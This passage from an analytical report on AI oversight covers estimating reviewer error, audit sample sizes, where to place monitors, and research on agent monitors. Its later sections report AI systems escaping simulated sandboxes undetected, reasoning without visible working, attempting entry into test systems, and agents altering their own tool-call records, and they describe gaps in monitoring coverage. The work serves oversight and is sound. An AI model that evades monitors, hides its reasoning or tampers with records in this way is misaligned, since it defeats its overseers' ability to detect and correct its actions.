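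*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were confident in their work but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because their generic checks weren't designed to find such defects. Two such people would produce similar lists, so they would seem, by the formula, to have found nearly everything. Reviewers with different methods or information are a better choice. For example, one could compare a letter with the patient's record while the other asks the doctor who treated the patient.

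Disagreement about what counts as an error has the opposite effect. In a test of *OmitEHR* (2026), a system that looks for missing information in AI-written hospital summaries, two clinicians judged the same 250 possible omissions. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but only 71 were meaningful to both. If each clinician accepted about the same number, the shortcut would give an estimate of another 17 that both had missed. But both clinicians had seen every item on the list and applied different standards, so the formula would treat their differences of opinion as missed omissions. Reviewers should therefore settle their disagreements before anyone uses the formula.

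### Skill and readiness to object

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. It compares how often a reviewer objects to faulty outputs with how often they object to good ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, give the usual measure of ability:

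*d′* = *z*(share of faulty outputs objected to) − *z*(share of good outputs objected to)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The table compares three imaginary reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
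| Objects to faulty outputs | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| Objects to good outputs | 16% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 42 | 25 | 42 |
| Objections to good outputs | 152 | 22 | 475 |
| Ability (*d′*) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

By this measure, A and B are equally able to tell errors from good outputs, but B needs more evidence before objecting. If B is missing too many errors, the hospital can ask B to object sooner and accept more false alarms. C catches as many errors as A, but only by objecting to half of the good outputs. Asking C to object less often would reduce the false alarms but let more errors through, so C needs better training or information.

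An override log can't provide these figures, because it doesn't show which outputs were faulty. The overseer needs a set of cases with known answers, such as planted errors mixed with outputs that experts have confirmed are sound.

A low *d′* also doesn't show why a reviewer is struggling. Gaube and colleagues, who treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task, distinguish between having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Training won't help a reviewer who lacks the right information, for example because they can't see the patient's original notes.

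Sterchi and colleagues found that *d′* isn't fully independent of readiness to object. They had 31 airport security officers inspect X-ray images, sometimes as usual and sometimes with instructions to object more readily. The officers' ability shouldn't have changed, but their *d′* fell when they objected more. One likely reason is that threats vary in how obvious they are, so the evidence from bags with threats is more spread out than the evidence from harmless bags. An alternative measure allows for this:

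*dₐ* = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(faulty objected to) − *s* × *z*(good objected to)]

Here *s* is the spread of the evidence from good outputs divided by the spread from faulty ones. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating both *d′* and this measure with *s* = 0.5. For the reviewers in the table, the second measure is about 1.9 for A and 1.3 for both B and C. A scores higher than C on both measures, but B scores about the same as A on *d′* and about the same as C on the second measure.

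It is unclear whether 0.5 is the right value for people who review AI-written text. An overseer can find out by asking reviewers to rate their confidence in each decision. The ratings show how their hits and false alarms would change if they objected more or less readily. Until then, a small difference in *d′* between a cautious reviewer and a strict one isn't good evidence that one is more able than the other.

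### Follow-up and comparisons between sites

These methods all rely on experts to recognise an error, but the affected person may know something no record contains, such as that they never had the operation listed in their letter. An overseer can select affected people at random, including those who never complained, ask them specific factual questions, and check any discrepancy against the record.

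Suppose a hospital phones 200 randomly chosen patients a week after they go home. It reaches 150 of them and confirms errors in six of their letters. That is 4% of the people who answered, but the rate for all 200 could be from 3% to 28%, depending on the 50 who didn't. Repeated calls cost more but narrow this range. In insurance and content moderation, experts could recheck a random sample of the decisions that people did not appeal to estimate their error rate, which appeal figures leave out.

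People can't report errors they have no way of noticing. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation* (2025) had linguists, clinicians and family caregivers each rate hospital discharge instructions translated by ChatGPT, by professionals, and by ChatGPT with a professional's corrections. A caregiver can judge whether instructions are clear but may not know that a fluent sentence contains the wrong dose.

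Some errors take months to appear. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies could track random samples of AI-generated research work and record what kind of review each item had, which defects surfaced later, and how long they took to surface. A fair comparison would allow the same amount of time for defects to surface in every item, because newer work will otherwise look better than older work.

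An overseer can also compare places or periods with and without the AI. Suppose readmissions fall from 12% to 11% after a hospital introduces AI-drafted summaries, while at a similar hospital without the AI they fall from 12% to 10%. The first hospital's rate is then one percentage point higher than expected, even though it fell. This assumes that the two hospitals' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if one of them also opened a new clinic.

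Choosing at random which doctors or sites get the AI is more reliable. The order of the work also matters. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, physicians always wrote the notes by hand first, so some of the time they saved may have come from already knowing the cases.

Comparisons of outcomes measure the combined effect of the AI and its reviewers, which is what matters most to patients, but they can easily miss a small effect. Suppose an AI system adds errors to 3% of letters and one in 20 of those errors causes serious harm. If 1% of patients suffer serious harm anyway, the rate rises to 1.15%. A study would need about 75,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An audit could find the errors by checking far fewer letters.

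### How many cases to check

An auditor who checks 300 random documents and finds no errors can rule out only error rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 1% of all documents contained an error, the probability of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a hospital sends 100,000 letters a year, up to about 1,000 of them could still contain an error.

As a rule of thumb, if an auditor finds no errors in *n* random cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For example, 58 AI-assisted discharge records contained no serious discrepancies, but the true rate could still have been one in 20. To lower the limit to 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

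These limits assume that the auditor never misses an error. If the auditor catches only 80% of errors, 300 apparently clean documents rule out error rates above about 1.25%, not 1%. The limits are much weaker for parts of the sample. If the 300 documents come equally from ten hospitals, each hospital has only 30, and its error rate could still be nearly 10%.

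## Where should monitoring sit?

An overseer who can make only a limited number of checks also has to decide where in the chain to make them. Researchers have mostly measured AI systems near the start of that chain. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% assessed its output, with some counted under both. The researchers found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. Their collection ended in early 2024, so newer work may do better.

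There are five main places to monitor:

- **The model provider** can read what its customers send to a hosted model and what the model replies.
- **The deployer's system** connects the model to the deployer's own records and rules.
- **The reviewer's decision** shows what a doctor, moderator or claims examiner accepted or changed.
- **The action in the world** leaves traces wherever it takes effect, such as at a pharmacy or on another company's server.
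- **The affected person** knows what happened to them, and their later records may show the outcome.

### Four harms seen from five places

The table shows whether an attentive observer at each place could recognise four of the harms discussed so far, using only what that observer normally has.

| Harm | Model provider | Deployer's system | Reviewer's decision | Action in the world | Affected person or outcome |
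| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong abbreviation in a discharge paper | Rarely: the text looks normal | Partly: the original note is on file but may be ambiguous | Yes, if the doctor checks what the note meant | Only if somebody acts on the wrong phrase | Sometimes: the patient may notice a condition they never had |
| Post wrongly removed | No: at most the post and a score | Partly: the log shows the removal, not whether it was right | Yes, if a moderator reads the post in context | The removal is visible, the mistake is not | Yes: the user knows what they meant |
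| Claim denied and never appealed | No | Partly: the log shows the refusal, not whether it was right | Yes, if the reviewer reads the file | The refusal is visible, the mistake is not | Partly: the patient knows how they fared but perhaps not the coverage rules |
| Agent enters a stranger's system | Often, if a monitor reads the session | Yes, if the software logs every tool call | Rarely: often nobody reviews the step | Yes, in the stranger's access logs | Sometimes: the owner may not notice |

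The break-in is the easiest case to detect early in the chain because the action itself is wrong. A log entry showing that an agent used someone else's password is usually enough to raise the alarm.

The other three harms look like ordinary, correct work. "Pulmonary embolism" is a normal phrase in a medical document, and it is wrong only if the doctor who wrote "PE" meant "physical examination". A wrongful removal or refusal produces the same log entry as a justified one. To recognise the mistake, an observer needs a fact about the patient, the post or the claim, and that fact is usually available only later in the chain.

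AI providers and the organisations that use their models have most of the power to prevent harm. A provider can block a model's reply within seconds, and a hospital can hold back a letter, but a patient can only complain after receiving it. So the people best placed to recognise an ordinary error often can't stop it, and it can happen again because the companies that could prevent it often don't know about it.

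The places also differ in other ways:

| | Model provider | Deployer's system | Reviewer's decision | Action in the world | Affected person or outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Many customers, but only hosted models | Every case at one organisation | Cases that somebody sends for review | Actions that leave a record | Everyone in principle, few in practice |
| Context | The text sent to the model | Local records and rules | Knowledge of the case | What happened, but not why | What the result meant for the person |
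| Speed | Seconds, if monitoring is live | Seconds | Before the decision takes effect | During the action or soon after | Days to years |
| Independence | Low | Low | Limited: usually works for the deployer | High, if an outsider keeps the log | High |
| Privacy cost | High: reads many organisations' text | Moderate: already holds the records | Low: already sees the case | Varies | Low for a complaint, higher for linking records |
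| Power to stop harm | Can block replies or close accounts | Can block any action it controls | Can reject one case at a time | Can sometimes block or reverse the action | Can complain |

These are typical ratings, and a particular arrangement can be better or worse. For example, a reviewer whose employer profits from refusals is less independent than a hospital doctor. The Cigna doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal must have brought almost no context to most of them.

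### What a provider can learn from usage

A provider can monitor many conversations, but it would invade many people's privacy if its staff read them all. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic studies usage without having staff read every conversation. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar conversations, and another model writes a summary of each group. Analysts can browse from broad categories, such as writing assistance, down to narrow ones.

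*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describes two further safeguards. The system removes small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, and a final model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. Researchers still stress-test such summaries for leaks, as in *CanaryBench* (2026).

The same safeguards make the method unsuitable for finding rare errors. Suppose hospitals send a provider 20,000 clinical notes in a month, and the model expands "PE" wrongly in 40 of them. Grouping by topic puts all 20,000 under something like "summarising discharge notes". Even if the software created a separate group for the 40 errors, it would delete that group for being too small. The provider wouldn't learn that 40 patients have a mistake in their papers. It would learn only that many hospitals use its model for discharge notes, which is a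 good reason to test the model on ambiguous abbreviations.

### The case for watching what an agent does

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) argues that a monitor for an AI agent should judge the agent's actions, wherever the harmful idea came from. A user may spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests, or an outsider may plant an instruction in something the agent reads. In both cases, the harm happens only when the agent acts.

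They describe a monitor by three choices:

- **View** is the part of the agent's trace that the monitor reads, such as only the latest message or the whole conversation.
- **Timing** is when the monitor makes a judgement, for example after every message or only after the agent's own messages.
- **Score** is how suspicious the monitor finds what it has read, here from 1 to 10. The monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold.

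The researchers tested 17 versions on about 6,200 transcripts. The table compares two that read the whole conversation so far but judge different things. It gives the AUC for each, which measures how well it separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the monitor judges | Goal spread over several requests | Instruction planted by an outsider |
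| --- | --- | --- |
| The content of the conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| The agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Judging actions greatly improves detection of one kind of misuse and barely reduces it for the other. This is a strong argument for monitoring actions, at least for harms that are visible in the action.

The monitors were much worse at flagging at the right time. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as well timed if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completes the goal. With flags capped at 10% of harmless transcripts, the action version flagged 94% of transcripts with a spread-out goal, but at best 43% at the right time. The best version flagged 50% at the right time. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

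An early flag can still prevent the harm, so these results are less worrying than the same number of late flags would be. But a company that stops agents before there is good evidence will also interrupt innocent work. On most of the models tested, action monitors flagged 28–48% of transcripts even when the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have begun to do harm.

One AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their tool calls, so the monitors may perform differently on real agents. The tests also didn't show how well the monitors would resist someone trying to evade them.

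Pramod and colleagues also note that a monitor's view is "bounded by what the deployer controls." Suppose one agent splits a harmful job into five harmless-looking parts and gives each to a different agent. A monitor could recognise the job by reading the five traces together, but might miss it if it reads them separately. If another company runs some of those agents, the deployer can't read their traces.

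Action monitoring also does little to catch the other three harms in the table. A tool call that saves a discharge letter looks the same whether the letter is right or wrong.

### How far visible reasoning can still help

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text as well as the actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that monitors given only the reasoning did significantly better than monitors given only the actions. Charnock and colleagues cite a similar finding by METR that access to reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

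This is consistent with the results of Pramod and colleagues, which concern what a monitor should judge. Their action monitors also read what the agent wrote. An overseer can use the agent's reasoning as evidence about what its next action is for.

That evidence may not remain available. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

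A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. It puts the limit for models that AISI had tested earlier at about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often they do this in ordinary use.

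AISI also told models to break out of simulated restricted environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

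OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some later training can give models more control over what they write. However, its two measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability itself.

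AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Companies should keep reading the reasoning while it is informative, but they shouldn't rely on it for safety. Records kept by the system an agent tries to enter are a valuable backup because they don't depend on what the agent writes. In one of AISI's tests, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert at AISI and did no damage.

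### Outside evaluators inside the laboratory

An accurate monitor can still miss an incident if nobody has connected it to the right system. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, to check for such gaps. They call this an embedded assessment.

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The monitoring didn't cover agents outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and it missed the calls agents made to subagents, the helpers they delegate work to. Changing one setting could also make an agent's activity look as if it came from elsewhere, which made it much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

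An overall coverage figure can mislead. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but its monitors of written reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, the failure was mainly due to missing coverage, and a better monitor in the same places would not have helped.

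Records can have gaps too. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts they examined. The agents had also altered the record of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work in the companies continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have an agreed route for raising serious concerns with the board. Companies could remove sensitive information before publication, but evaluators would keep editorial control. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments.

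Companies may hesitate to volunteer for evaluation because evaluators might learn trade secrets or find problems that lead to lawsuits. Requiring evaluators to use restricted devices and to wait before joining a competitor would help protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that let a company withdraw before publication. These might persuade more companies to take part, but they would also let a company suppress the findings that the public most needs.

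Embedded assessments greatly improve independence and coverage at the provider. But an evaluator at an AI company still lacks context about patients, posts or claims, and so can't tell, for example, whether a hospital letter is right. Deployers need their own independent checks for that.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a third-party assurance process that examines both how an organisation built and runs a system and the system's results. Assessors use a set of interview questions for each group involved, from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects. The researchers tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They found early signs that it identifies problems specific to each system, but they haven't shown that it reduces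 harm.

### A channel for the people affected

Interviews reach only the people an assessor finds at the time of the assessment. A permanent reporting channel would let anyone affected raise a problem at any time. Social media users and insured patients already have appeal systems, but the owner of a website that an agent has overloaded may have nobody obvious to contact.

To cover all four harms, a channel would have to accept reports from people who never used the AI system and may only suspect that one was involved. They should need to state only what happened and when, leaving investigators to identify the model. The channel should also let a relative or an organisation report on someone's behalf, since a person recovering from surgery may not have the energy to dispute a letter.

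An independent body should receive a copy of each report. Otherwise the company that made the mistake would control the only record of the complaint, and an insurer that saves money on refusals would have little reason to look for a pattern. The body would also need the power to demand the relevant records, because an outside reviewer can do little without them. The dispute centre, for example, had to decide most of its cases without seeing the content.

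A reporting channel isn't enough if people can't find it or staff don't check it. Facebook and Instagram users needed up to 20 clicks to report illegal content, and Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email about a breach.

Even a good reporting channel will miss errors that people can't recognise, and the number of reports can't serve as an error rate. The channel is mainly useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for. Auditors can then measure how common those harms are in a random sample.

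### Objections to monitoring later in the chain

People who favour monitoring close to the model have four good objections to relying on actions and outcomes.

Monitoring late in the chain can catch a harm after it is too late to undo. Nobody can take back private data once an agent has sent it to a stranger, so agents need live monitoring and firm limits on what they can reach. AISI introduced both after agents in one of its tests acted against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Other mistakes can still be corrected later, even if some harm has already occurred. A hospital can correct a letter a week later, and a platform can restore a post. Monitoring early in the chain can also happen late, because companies often run monitors after the agent has acted, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

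Following up with people and monitoring agents thoroughly are both expensive. A hospital that spends 15 minutes on each of 200 patients, including the call and a check of the records, needs 50 hours. A monitor that rereads an agent's whole conversation after each of 100 messages processes 5,050 messages in total (1 + 2 + … + 100), about 50 times as many as one that reads each message once. The AI analysis alone in METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI cost roughly $400,000. Cost therefore depends more on how many cases an overseer examines, and how closely, than on where the monitoring takes place.

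The privacy objection is strongest when an overseer links records from several organisations, because the combined file can reveal more than any of its parts. It is much weaker when a hospital checks a random sample of its own letters. The hospital already holds those records, whereas sending them to a provider for monitoring would disclose them to another company. Sampling also exposes far fewer people than reading every letter.

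Finally, later monitoring could overwhelm reviewers with complaints and false alarms, though monitoring near the model can also produce too many false alarms. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, of which 1,000 are harmful. A monitor that flags 94% of the harmful tasks and 10% of the harmless ones raises 940 correct flags and 99,900 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Even at a false alarm rate of 2%, fewer than one in 20 would be correct. The overseer sets the size of a random audit in advance, so it can't overwhelm reviewers, but a complaints channel would need staff to sort the reports.

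### What a shared case number would add

The observer who recognises an error often can't prevent the next one, so their records need to be linked to those of whoever can. One simple way is to give each case a number that stays with it from the AI's output to the letter or decision that reaches the affected person.

Suppose an auditor checks three discharge letters and their AI drafts:

| Case number | AI draft | Signed letter | What the doctor did |
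| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4821 | Wrong | Right | Corrected the error |
| 4822 | Right | Wrong | Added an error |
| 4823 | Wrong | Wrong | Missed the error |

If nothing linked the drafts to the letters, the auditor would find two errors in the drafts and two in the letters, and might conclude that the doctor's review had no effect. Case numbers let the auditor match each draft to its letter and see that the doctor fixed one error, missed another and added a third.

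The number also helps after a complaint. If the patient in case 4823 reports being wrongly listed as having a condition, the hospital can find the draft and see that the AI expanded an abbreviation incorrectly. It can then search other drafts for the same mistake, contact the patients affected, and send the provider an example with names removed. A patient who had no power to stop the error would therefore help prevent more like it.

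A shared number would let a monitor combine the traces of several agents working on the same job, as Pramod and colleagues' example of a divided task requires. Software outside the agents' control should attach the number, since OpenAI's agents altered their own records. If that software also includes the number in requests to other companies, a website's owner could quote it when reporting a problem.

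A random number for each case is safer than a permanent number for each person, which would make it easy to track people across organisations. This is especially true if each organisation keeps its own records and releases them only for a complaint or an authorised audit. A case number doesn't reveal errors by itself, and it won't help if an organisation has deleted its part of the record.

### Dividing 1,000 audits

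An overseer still has to decide how many checks to devote to cases that somebody has already flagged. Suppose hospitals send 100,000 AI-drafted letters a year. Monitors, doctors and patients flag 5,000 of them, and 20% of those contain an error. Of the other 95,000, 1% do. That makes 1,000 errors among the flagged letters and 950 among the rest, or 1,950 in total, but the overseer doesn't know these figures.

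The overseer can audit 1,000 letters, chosen at random within each group. The table shows approximate 95% margins for the estimated total number of errors.

| Flagged letters checked | Unflagged letters checked | Errors found, on average | Margin on the estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 | No estimate possible |
| 900 | 100 | 181 | ±1,900 |
| 500 | 500 | 105 | ±800 |
| 175 | 825 | 43 | ±700 |

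Checking only flagged letters finds the most errors to correct, but it reveals nothing about the 950 unflagged letters. Adding 100 of those to the check barely helps, because there is a 37% chance that none of them contains an error, and the overseer might then wrongly conclude that every error gets flagged. Adding 500 instead reduces that chance to less than 1%.

The bottom row gives the most accurate total. Statisticians find this split by dividing the audits in proportion to:

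number of letters in the group × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the group's error rate. The result is 2,000 (5,000 × 0.4) for the flagged letters and about 9,450 (95,000 × 0.0995) for the others, so about 17.5% of the audits should go to flagged letters.

An even split is probably the best choice for the first year. It finds more than twice as many errors as the most accurate split, and its margin of error is only slightly wider. The overseer can adjust the split after that. If the unflagged letters turned out to have an error rate of only 0.1%, the most accurate split would be about 400 flagged and 600 unflagged.

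This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but one missed break-in could do more harm than hundreds of badly worded letters. For agents that might enter a stranger's system, a company should therefore investigate every credible flag immediately and pay for random checks separately.
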